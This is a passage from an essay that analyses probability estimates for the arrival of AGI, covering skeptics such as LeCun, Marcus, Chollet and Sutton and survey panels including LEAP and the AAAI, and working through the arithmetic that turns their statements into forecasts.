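She could also reach a low probability by a different argument, because she thinks several discoveries are missing, such as a way to learn from video as well as from text. If AGI needs three independent discoveries like this, the chance of all three within seven years is 0.047 cubed, or roughly 1 in 9,400. This calculation uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method and has the same weaknesses, because one advance may bring the others closer or make one of them unnecessary.

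By Bayes' rule, lowering Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 to 1 in 10,000 requires evidence that is about 870 times more likely if AGI will not arrive by then than if it will. Starting from 1%, the evidence must be about 100 times more likely. Slow productivity growth in 2025 is far weaker evidence than that, because we might well have seen it even if AGI were going to arrive in 2035.

The case against AGI by 2035 could also be wrong. Someone who is 99% sure of it, and who would give AGI by that date a 5% chance if the case failed, has to put the overall probability at 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, at least. Bouchard's claim about novel ideas failed within about a year, so 99% seems too high. Scott Alexander allows for error in the opposite direction in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, keeping some probability on dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

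None of this supports an estimate as high as 10%. A person persuaded by Bouchard's arguments could reasonably put the chance at 1%, and she has said she doesn't really disagree with the superforecasters who gave 1% by 2030.

### People who reject the question

Alexander also allows for late dates because some smart people, such as the "AI as normal technology" team, seem to think they are possible. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. After a method is invented, companies have to build reliable products with it, and people have to reorganize their work around those products. Laws, habits and the consequences of mistakes all slow this down.

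Narayanan and Kapoor's view leaves little use for a date at which AI becomes human-level, because nothing in particular has to happen on that date. They also distrust probability estimates. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argued that a credible probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and that forecasts of an AI catastrophe have neither. The same objection applies to most forecasts of AGI.

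In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which takes a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who would leave things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, so their position should not be read as a low probability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence follows. They dispute the pace of AI's effects, which they think depends more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

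You could accept all of that and still give a 40% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035, as long as you expect that most offices won't be using it that way yet. Alexander, who expects much faster change, also separates AI being able to do the work from AI doing it. He gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

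The linguist Emily Bender co-wrote the paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together based on how words usually combine, without understanding their meaning. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a jumble of unrelated technologies. If they are right, "AGI by 2035" is too vague to have a probability. A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking about something concrete, such as LEAP's threshold of 90% of non-physical tasks. It is unclear from Bender's argument whether she would consider that outcome unlikely or just irrelevant.

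The roboticist Rodney Brooks is easier to pin down. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded in public every year since. He gave a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does the label "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. That rules out the next ten or fifteen years for anyone who thinks human-level AI needs such understanding. But a flat "not before 2050" could come from someone who privately gives it 5% or from someone who gives it one in a million. (Critics of language models who do expect AGI within a couple of decades are a different group, and a large one.)

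### Whether a refusal implies a number

Most skeptics who decline to give a probability are plainly unimpressed by talk of AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why they shouldn't be treated as if they had said zero. Declining also doesn't always mean being very uncertain, which might be a reason to give AGI a decent chance. Bender, for example, declines because she thinks the question is confused.

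Some skeptics decline to give a probability because they think discoveries can't be predicted. Bouchard takes a version of this argument from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that predicting a discovery is as hard as making it. If Deutsch is right, his argument counts equally against confident forecasts of AGI by 2030 and an estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance by 2032.

The bets a skeptic accepts or declines can sometimes indicate an upper limit on the probability they would give. Someone who turns down a bet that pays $100 for every $1 staked if AGI arrives by 2035 may think the chance is below about 1%, but they may also dislike gambling, doubt that people will agree on whether AGI has arrived, or not expect money to matter much if it has. Even an accepted bet, like Marcus's with Brundage, may set only a very loose limit.

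Refusals to give a probability can greatly change the estimate attributed to "the typical expert". In the 2023 survey, the median answer for the chance of HLMI within ten years was 10%. Suppose that for every six people who answered, four others had refused on principle. Counting the refusals as zeros would move the combined median to about the 17th percentile of the original answers, which is close to 0%. Counting them as high estimates would move it to about the 83rd percentile, which is close to 50%.

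## 2024 to 2026: critics of large language models who still name a date

Several of the best-known critics of language models think human-level AI could arrive within ten or twenty years. They believe the industry is relying on the wrong method, and most of them are developing a different one. Yann LeCun, François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Jeff Hawkins have each said roughly how long it might take, while Gary Marcus mostly says when it will not happen. Their remarks include one explicit probability, some round numbers of years and a few best-case estimates, which are easy to confuse.

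### Yann LeCun

LeCun argues that a language model learns how people write about the world but has no working model of the world itself. His world models are supposed to fill that gap. A system that can predict the consequences of its actions can plan by comparing them. LeCun complained in an April lecture that everybody was talking about agents, yet almost no agents could predict the outcome of their own actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

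*Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported that in April 2017 LeCun thought researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence. *Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'* (2024) reported that by October 2024 he thought world models could get there in about a decade. The wait he predicted had shrunk a lot, but the date may have moved much less. "Decades" from 2017 means 2037 at the earliest, and a decade from October 2024 is 2034.

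LeCun's other remarks are harder to reconcile. In another 2024 interview, he said that the work would take "at least a decade and probably much more", because it would run into problems that nobody had seen yet. On a different occasion, he said it would take five to ten years if every plan succeeded, but that this would almost certainly not happen. Then, when some people were suggesting that OpenAI's new o3 model might already be AGI, The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reported his view that AGI was still several years off, but not centuries or even decades.

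Someone who expects human-level AI in the late 2030s could plausibly have made all of these remarks, but they suggest very different probabilities for 2034. The chance by then is about 50% if "a decade or so" is a median, but closer to 5% if LeCun literally meant that success almost certainly won't happen within ten years. He does not give a test for "human-level" in any of these remarks, though his talks make clear that it includes understanding the physical world.

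In 2026 he mostly ruled out early dates. He said at Brown that, at the very best, within five years people might be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence, but would not have reached it. He reasoned that throughout 70 years of AI, the problem had always turned out harder than researchers thought.

LeCun gave no new date in October. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with rogue AI agents did not worry him, but that claim is about danger, not timing. In Seoul eleven days later, he argued that AI advances gradually, field by field, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over. This argument doesn't imply a date, since gradual progress could reach human level in 2034 or in 2060. He also qualified his usual criticism, saying that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people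 have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park (2026), in the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

### Gary Marcus

Marcus's main technical objection goes back to an experiment he described in 1998. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. They had learned to fill in gaps between their examples without learning the general rule of copying the input.

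In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus said that large language models break down on problems too far from their training data. He wants researchers to try combining neural networks with classical AI, which uses explicit symbols and rules, but he doubts this would be enough by itself.

Asked whether the industry would change direction, he said that someone would have a better idea at some point, and that it "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". That range includes almost every possible date, and it refers to when the idea might arrive rather than when human-level AI might be built.

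Marcus's firmer statements are all about when AGI will not arrive. In *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, he stood by his prediction that it will not arrive by 2029, the year Kurzweil has long favored. In October 2025, Marcus (2025) called anyone who expected the current paradigm to be close to AGI "delusional". In September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, doubted Musk's forecast that AI would do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He had twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet on such predictions and got no answer. Most recently, at a conference in Dubai in December 2026, he said that AGI will not come in 2027. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that he again criticized current systems as unreliable and lacking deep understanding.

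The tasks Marcus sets are the clearest guide to what he would accept as AGI. The ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage include writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify. Few people could do any of these. In September 2026 Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten. The proof task is the most likely to change that count, because AI has recently advanced fastest in mathematics. A challenge he set in 2014 is much closer to what an ordinary person can do. It requires AI to watch a new film and explain why the characters act as they do or why a line is funny.

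In mid-2025 he also published nine predictions for 2029, including that there will still be plenty of jobs in which human experts far outclass AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #123*, objected that this isn't a bold claim, because it doesn't even specify digital jobs. The prediction would come true even if AI did all office work but could not match a good plumber.

Ruling out the 2020s leaves the 2030s open. Marcus has said that AGI might not arrive by 2050 but that he expects it by 2100, so suppose his median were 2075. Suppose also that he gave no chance at all to the years before 2030 and that the yearly chance were constant afterwards. The probability by the end of 2036 would then be

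1 − 0.5^(7/46) ≈ 10%

Marcus has not endorsed either assumption, and he could consistently believe that human-level AI will probably arrive much later. But his public dates are also compatible with a non-negligible chance that it arrives in the mid-2030s.

### François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Jeff Hawkins

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and thinks that language models rely largely on memorized patterns. He favors program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it has seen and then applies that program to a new case. In 2024 he said that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

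Despite his criticisms of language models, Chollet had by late 2025 shortened his AGI forecast from about ten years to about five. That puts AGI around 2030, earlier than most surveyed researchers predict. His forecast requires that program synthesis be the missing ingredient and that researchers solve everything else AGI needs within about five years. Bouchard, who finds his criticisms incisive, is extremely doubtful of both. She is right that the criticisms don't depend on the forecast.

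Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He objects that language models learn by imitating what people have written rather than from their own experience. According to Marcus, Sutton wrote in September 2025 that he agreed with Marcus's critiques. Sutton's own research program, the Alberta Plan, dates from 2022.

Sutton is the only one of the five critics to have given an explicit probability. In a 2024 interview he put the chance that "we'll understand intelligence" by 2030 at 25%. He also described 2030 as a date to strive for even though the attempt would probably fail.

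Understanding intelligence might not mean having built it. If understanding it by 2030 gave an even chance of a working machine by 2035, Sutton's figure would imply a 12.5% chance of human-level AI by 2035, plus something for the possibility that the understanding comes between 2030 and 2035. The even chance is made up, and Sutton may have meant that understanding and building would come together. It is also possible to build a machine without understanding it, as AI companies regularly do.

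Hawkins, who co-founded Numenta, wants to copy the brain more closely. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of many thousands of similar units called cortical columns, and Hawkins thinks that each one learns a model of the world through sensing and movement. Language models have nothing like this. Asked about building a machine that can think like a human, he said that it would not take decades and could be "a matter of a few years, optimistically". He did not say how likely this best case was.

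### Ege Erdil and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as his example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, about 20 years after he made the estimate. Remote work means jobs that people can do entirely through a computer, so automating it doesn't require robots.

In 2023, Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra each published a probability distribution for when a similar event would occur, the arrival of AI that could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Ord notes that the three curves had similar shapes, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped considerably despite their very different medians. Erdil has since moved his forecast earlier, and Kokotajlo has moved his later.

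The 2045 median alone doesn't give a probability for 2035, but it allows a rough estimate. If the yearly chance were constant from 2025, the probability by 2035 would be 1 − 0.5^(1/2), or about 29%. If the yearly chance started at zero and rose in a straight line, the probability would be about 16%. So the representative of long timelines plausibly gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will be able to do all remote work by 2035, unless he expects the difficulty to last until the 2040s and then end quite suddenly.

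In 2023, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%. Although he doubts AGI will come that soon, he thinks it would be dangerous, and he works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He worries that others who share this concern are neglecting plans that would take decades to work.

Benson-Tilsen makes his argument most fully in a written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He argues that a powerful mind requires many ideas about how to learn and think. Evolution found those ideas through an enormous search that tested whole organisms over their lifetimes, while human researchers have found only a few. He considers current AI's performance weak evidence that it contains the rest, because it does badly on truly novel problems and needs far more data than people do. A person with all the knowledge in a language model, he adds, could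 also do many things that the model cannot.

He uses "AGI" to mean something that can come up with ideas for itself, as children do when they form the concept of a chair before they attach the word to it. He accepts that AI keeps mastering new tasks, but asks why anyone should conclude that it will soon master truly creative ones.

His opponent, who gave self-improving general intelligence about even odds by 2029, answered that AI companies had already changed their methods twice when the old ones approached a limit. A model trained only to predict human text can at best match what people write. With ChatGPT, companies added training on human ratings, so the limit became what people can recognize as good. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which raised the limit again. The opponent also pointed to experiments in which small models matched GPT-2,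 a 2019 language model, after training on about as much text as a child encounters.

A listener to an earlier round of the debate had compared the search for AGI to a game of whack-a-mole, because fixing one shortcoming only reveals another. The opponent accepted the comparison but pointed out that researchers can keep trying after a failure. They also may not need to fix every shortcoming themselves if AI with serious gaps is good enough to speed up the research.

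That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the obstacles are permanent, but it is a weaker argument for 2029, because we still don't know how many attempts it will take. Some of Benson-Tilsen's evidence is also out of date. Both sides agreed at the time that language models failed when they had to go beyond textbook mathematics, but an OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. That should raise his estimate somewhat, though it doesn't affect the argument about data.

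### What each statement supports

| Person | Statement | Event | What follows for the near term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun, 2024 | A decade or so | Human-level AI | Possibly a median near 2034 |
| LeCun, 2024 | At least a decade, probably much more | Human-level AI | Little chance before 2034 |
| LeCun, 2026 | Not within five years, even at best | Human intelligence | Little chance before spring 2031 |
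| Marcus | Not by 2029 | AGI by his own criteria | Little chance this decade |
| Chollet, 2025 | About five years | AGI | Possibly a median near 2030 |
| Sutton, 2024 | 25% by 2030 | Understanding intelligence | A probability, but perhaps of a different event |
| Hawkins | A few years, optimistically | A machine that thinks like a human | An early date of unknown probability |
| Erdil | Median of 2045 | Full automation of remote work | Roughly 16–29% by 2035, with assumptions |
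| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | 3–10% within 10 to 15 years | AGI | 3–10% by the mid-2030s |

In the table, only Benson-Tilsen states a probability of AGI itself for roughly the next ten years. It is generous to read a round number, such as Karpathy's "decade", as "possibly a median".

A minimum such as LeCun's "at least a decade" excludes the first ten years but doesn't indicate how likely human-level AI is in any later period. It would be equally true if human-level AI arrived in 2035 or 2135. LeCun adds "probably much more", which puts more than half of the probability well after 2034, but he could still give 2035 to 2039 a 20% chance or a 2% chance.

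A best case could in principle become a lower quantile. If LeCun's "everything goes great" describes the luckiest outcome in twenty, his five to ten years become a 5% chance by about 2034. But people are bad at imagining how well things could go in one case out of twenty, and LeCun's best case seems to require every part of his own plan to work, which may be much less likely than that. It also leaves out the chance that somebody else gets there first. (Helen Toner reads remarks like these as a sign of how short even "long" timelines have become.)

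### Two routes to human-level AI

Someone can be almost sure that language models will never reach human level and still think that human-level AI has a fair chance of arriving soon. Let A be the probability that the current route gets there by a given year. Let B be the probability that another route gets there by then if the current one does not. The total is

P = A + (1 − A) × B

A critic might give language models a 5% chance of reaching human level by 2036, and other approaches a 10% chance if language models fail. The total is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, most of which comes from the other approaches. If the critic becomes certain that language models are a dead end, the total falls only to 10%.

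Someone who gives human-level AI less than a 1% chance by 2036 has to give less than 1% both to reaching it with language models and to reaching it with another method. Arguments against language models, however good, can lower only the first probability. Keeping the second low requires a separate argument that nobody will find and finish another method in time, and critics who are building such a method are unlikely to make that argument.

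B is hard to estimate because it depends on why the current route fails. Marcus complains that venture capitalists want to fund only language models, leaving "no oxygen left for anything else". If he is right, a visible failure would free money, computers and talented people for other ideas. But it could also start a general collapse in funding, as disappointments in AI have done before. The obstacle might also be common to every route. If nobody knows how to make machines learn from as few examples as people do, program synthesis and world models may get stuck on the same problem.

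Language models can also raise B without reaching human level themselves. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software development matters because AI researchers spend much of their time on both. A language model that writes good code and finds proofs could help them develop its replacement sooner.

To use the formula, a forecaster must also decide what counts as the current route. Today's systems already combine a language model with reinforcement learning, and many write and run code, which is a step toward the mixture of neural networks and classical AI that Marcus recommends. A company might add a world model to a language model in 2030 and reach human level in 2033. LeCun could then say that language models had failed, while the company could say that they had succeeded. The total P is the same either way, as long as the forecaster counts the hybrid in exactly one of A and B. A forecaster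 who sees the choice as language models or something completely new could easily leave the hybrid out.

### Critics with a rival method

LeCun, Sutton and Hawkins each have a research program that competes with language models. This makes them better judges of some things, because they have spent years on problems that language model companies could mostly ignore and know from experience which parts of their own plans do not work yet.

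Critics who are developing an alternative also have a reason to be optimistic about it. Hardly anyone devotes a career to a method they expect to take 80 years to succeed, and investors are even less patient. LeCun's company is best placed to raise money if people believe both that language models will fail and that his alternative could work within a reasonable time. As far as anyone can tell, he sincerely holds both opinions, and he held them before he had a company to finance.

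LeCun seems aware of the problem. Bouchard recalls an interview in which he said that many people had claimed to have the solution to AGI and all had been wrong, so listeners should not believe him either, although he still thought he was right. She concludes that his dates and Sutton's are better read as goals than as forecasts. Even as forecasts, they are not especially early. LeCun set out his plan in a 2022 paper, so "at least a decade" from 2024 means at least twelve years between the plan and the finished machine.

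One of her readers objected to counting from 2022. Research programs often spend years in obscurity before they produce anything impressive, and the next successful method may already be well into that period, so a forecast should consider only how much longer it will take. The objection is reasonable but not much help in practice, because an outsider can't tell which of hundreds of obscure programs is about to become prominent.

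Bouchard also points out that Chollet, LeCun, Hawkins and Sutton propose four different methods, so unless the answer combines several of them, at least three of the four must be wrong about what is missing. This is a good reason not to adopt any one critic's date, but a weaker reason for a low B. Someone who gives each of the four programs just a 3% chance of being the first to reach human-level AI within ten years thinks each critic is almost certainly wrong about their own timetable. But since only one program can be first, the chances add up to 12%, before counting other programs.

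3% may be far too high for a plan that exists mainly on paper. The four critics can't supply a better number, because each would presumably give a high figure for one program and low figures for the other three. So A and B are best taken from different people. The critics' technical arguments are useful evidence about A, but someone with no method to promote, such as Benson-Tilsen, may be a better guide to B.

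### The AAAI panel

In March 2025 a panel of the AI association AAAI reported that many researchers share the critics' main doubt. Voss writes that 76% of the 475 AI researchers surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, and mentions diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data as reasons. Bouchard cites the result as one of her reasons to doubt that AGI is near.

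The result is evidence about A, and fairly good evidence that only a minority of researchers are confident in scaling. But it doesn't establish a probability even for A, because "unlikely" could mean 5% to one person and 30% to another. If the 76% gave scaling a 10% chance on average and the other 24% gave it 50%, the average for the whole sample would be about 20%.

The question also does not cover new methods, from which most of the critics in this section expect AGI to come. A respondent who thinks that one more breakthrough is necessary and will probably come by 2032 belongs with the 76%, as does one who thinks that AGI is 200 years away. The phrase "current approaches" has also become less clear since March 2025, because companies have kept changing how they train their models. Some respondents might regard the systems of late 2026 as scaled-up versions of what they had in mind, while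 others might say that the new training methods are the kind of change they thought was necessary.

The 76% is therefore compatible with the median 10% chance of HLMI by 2033 in the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, and with a much higher figure. The question has no deadline, so the answers don't show how soon people expect AGI. Chollet, whose estimate is five years, would count as a doubter of scaling, even though he expects AGI sooner than a believer who thinks scaling will succeed in 2070.

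## 2025 and 2026: new panels of experts, economists and superforecasters

The AAAI panel's question had no deadline, and most of the critics' dates have no percentages. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the XPT, started a monthly survey that asks for both dates and probabilities. In 2026 it published a study in which economists gave probabilities for three scenarios for 2030. Superforecasters now give AGI by mid-century a much higher probability than they did in 2022, though some of the increase may come from how the institute asked the question.

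### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. By comparison, the XPT's figures for AGI came from no more than 15 experts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions as LEAP's experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the organizers looked for people whom a policymaker would be likely to consult. In the first three rounds, or waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing.

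Arvind Narayanan had argued that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. He co-wrote the paper, but most of its questions concern quantities that somebody will eventually measure, such as the share of American electricity that AI uses in 2030. For these, panelists give a median forecast and 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement among experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They found no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, despite economists' reputation for doubting AI.

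No dataset will show that AGI exists, so a majority of the panel decides whether it does. The institute set up LEAP as a three-year survey, so someone would have to reconvene the panel to decide the question in 2039 or 2050.

LEAP asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Its definition requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost. This is a demanding standard, because AI that falls short in even one occupation doesn't meet it. But the comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs by using AI.

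The experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports a slightly earlier median year for them, 2047. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about a 40% chance by 2047, an estimate as rough as the experts' figures.

The institute's summary of the wave has no date for any chance smaller than 25%, so a figure for the mid-2030s requires interpolation. If the yearly chance is constant from May 2026, the experts' 20% by 2039 implies about 16% by the end of 2036. If the yearly chance starts at zero and climbs steadily, the figure is about 13%. The same two assumptions give 22% and 12% for the superforecasters. Their range is wider because their only available date, 2047, is further away. A superforecaster who sees almost no chance of AGI before 2040 could give a probability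 below both figures.

### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

The table compares these answers with the XPT's. The 2026 figures for 2050 are implied, and the others are median answers.

| | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Just over 40% | 80% |
| Experts, 2022 | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts, 2026 | About 40% | 80% |

The superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2050 doubled, while their probability by 2100 rose by only about five percentage points. They seem to have changed their minds much more about when AGI will come than about whether it will. Their estimate for the mid-2030s also rose, from roughly 3–7% in 2022 to about 12–22%. The experts' figures fell slightly, but the 2022 group was too small and too differently chosen for this to be evidence that experts have become more cautious.

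The superforecasters' increase is hard to interpret because the two surveys covered different events. The 2022 survey had no written definition of AGI and counted it as having arrived when Nick Bostrom said it had. Bostrom might accept a system that LEAP's definition excludes, such as one that cost fifty times as much as a human worker or failed at a few professions. If LEAP's standard is harder to meet, superforecasters have moved further than the table shows. But Bostrom might also require something that LEAP leaves out, such as skill with physical objects.

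The two surveys also asked the question differently. The XPT asked for the probability of AGI by 2050, while LEAP asked people to suppose that AGI will come this century and then name years. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, asking for years instead of probabilities raised the median chance of HLMI within 20 years from 30% to 50%. A proportional increase would raise 20.5% to about 34% without anyone changing their mind. The effect may be smaller for superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities than most AI researchers. Both surveys asked for the chance by 2100 as a probability, and that figure hardly moved.

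Another possibility is that the two groups of superforecasters differed from the start, since those who skipped the XPT's question about Bostrom seem to have been more skeptical. The change since 2022 is far larger if measured from the 13% by 2070 given in the survey after the tournament.

### The same people, nine months later

LEAP has also asked one broad question twice in the same words, which avoids most of these problems. In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, and again in Wave 8, panelists forecast how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity is a technology of the century (level 8), agriculture is a technology of the millennium (level 9) and the rise of humans is level 10.

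| People who answered both times | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | 0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | 0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | 0.07 |

A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to the average superforecaster moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters, 38%, thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade. By 2026 the largest group, 43%, chose technology of the century. Since the same people answered the same question both times, at least part of their shift toward faster progress is real. They also had more to correct than AI experts did. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more.

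Individual answers moved in both directions, however. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some had presumably seen something that changed their minds, and others may have read the scale differently the second time.

The question is also about impact, and AI could have an enormous impact without matching people at everything. AGI that arrived in 2039 would also have had little time to change the world by 2040. In Wave 8, the average expert gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Experts' other answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is higher than the 11% for level 10, so many of them probably expect AGI to arrive some time before its full effects.

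### A share of votes reported as a probability

In its first wave, LEAP also asked how far AI would advance by the end of 2030, and offered three scenarios. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. With rapid progress, AI does years of research in months or days, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker.

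In November 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the difference and compared it to an election, in which a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

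To get from the share to a probability, we need to know how well the panelist expects the panel to judge. Let *p* be the panelist's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it were, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it weren't. The expected share is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, an expected share of 23% implies that *p* is about 16%. If *b* is 20%, because the panelist thinks many colleagues are easily impressed, *p* is only about 4%. If *b* is zero, *p* is about 26%. The published 23% could therefore come from people with very different opinions about AI.

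Some respondents also probably didn't answer the question as written. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and nothing at the end reminded respondents that they were predicting a vote. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. If the survey's designers could mistake the answers for probabilities, other respondents probably made the same mistake, and nobody can separate their answers from the rest.

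The institute's researchers asked about a vote because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but votes can be counted and used to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger also argued that the method separates a panelist's own opinion from the panel's, since a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict what everyone else will say. One of the critics replied that the institute could have asked separate questions about the probability of each scenario and about the vote.

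By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Karger fairly pointed out that the report's main findings rested on many other questions. But few of those covered AI progress as a whole, and people tend to quote figures like a one-in-four chance of something close to human-level AI by 2030.

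### What economists think of 2030

In a separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same scenarios but asked for probabilities. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI experts from industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. The table shows each group's average probability that each scenario would best match 2030.

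| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 69 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 52 | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 401 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The public gave the rapid scenario the highest probability, which is a reason to be careful with all four numbers. Someone with no idea what will happen might give each scenario a one-in-three chance, and a few such answers would raise a 14% average. The medians for economists and superforecasters are both 10%, lower than their averages.

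The economists may also be atypical. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147, about 3%, finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. Adjusting for experience and region barely changed the results, but it can't correct for other traits that make people willing to spend a working day on a questionnaire about AI. In February 2026, the median expert on LEAP's own panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the median among all the experts in the Karger study.

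As defined, the rapid scenario is close to human-level AI. Karger and colleagues summarize it as a future in which "AI systems surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks." An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenario is stricter than LEAP's definition of AGI because it requires capable robots and doesn't allow AI to cost five times as much as people. It is looser because AI has to surpass humans only in most tasks, while LEAP's AGI has to succeed in every office profession.

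The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of the scenario vary. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the study, describes AI that outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent CEO. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on LEAP's ninth wave, describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans "across cognitive and physical tasks". A reader of the second summary could easily conclude that economists give superhuman AI a 14% chance by 2030, a stronger claim than they made.

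### "Best matches" and "will happen"

The economists gave a 14% chance that a panel of experts would find the rapid scenario a better description of 2030 than the other two. This is not the same as a 14% chance that everything in the scenario will happen by then. With only three options, the rapid scenario covers every future that is closer to it than to the moderate one, including many that fall well short of it.

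If the scenarios are placed on a line, with moderate progress at 50 and rapid progress at 100, any future above 75 is closer to the rapid scenario. An economist who gives a 4% chance to reaching 100 or more, and a 10% chance to ending up between 75 and 100, should therefore answer 14%, even though the chance of the rapid scenario actually coming true is 4%. The study did not include a question about how the 14% divides, so 4% is only an example.

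Progress is also uneven, which makes the best match harder to predict. By 2030, AI might outdo every paralegal and programmer while robots still can't cope with an unfamiliar kitchen. Judges who care most about office work would call that rapid progress, but those who give robots equal weight might call it moderate. In the second case, AI that met LEAP's definition of AGI would not count toward the 14%. Still, saying that the rapid scenario will be the best match is a weaker claim overall than saying it will happen in full. If it happens in full, it will almost certainly be the best match, but it could also be the best match without happening in full.

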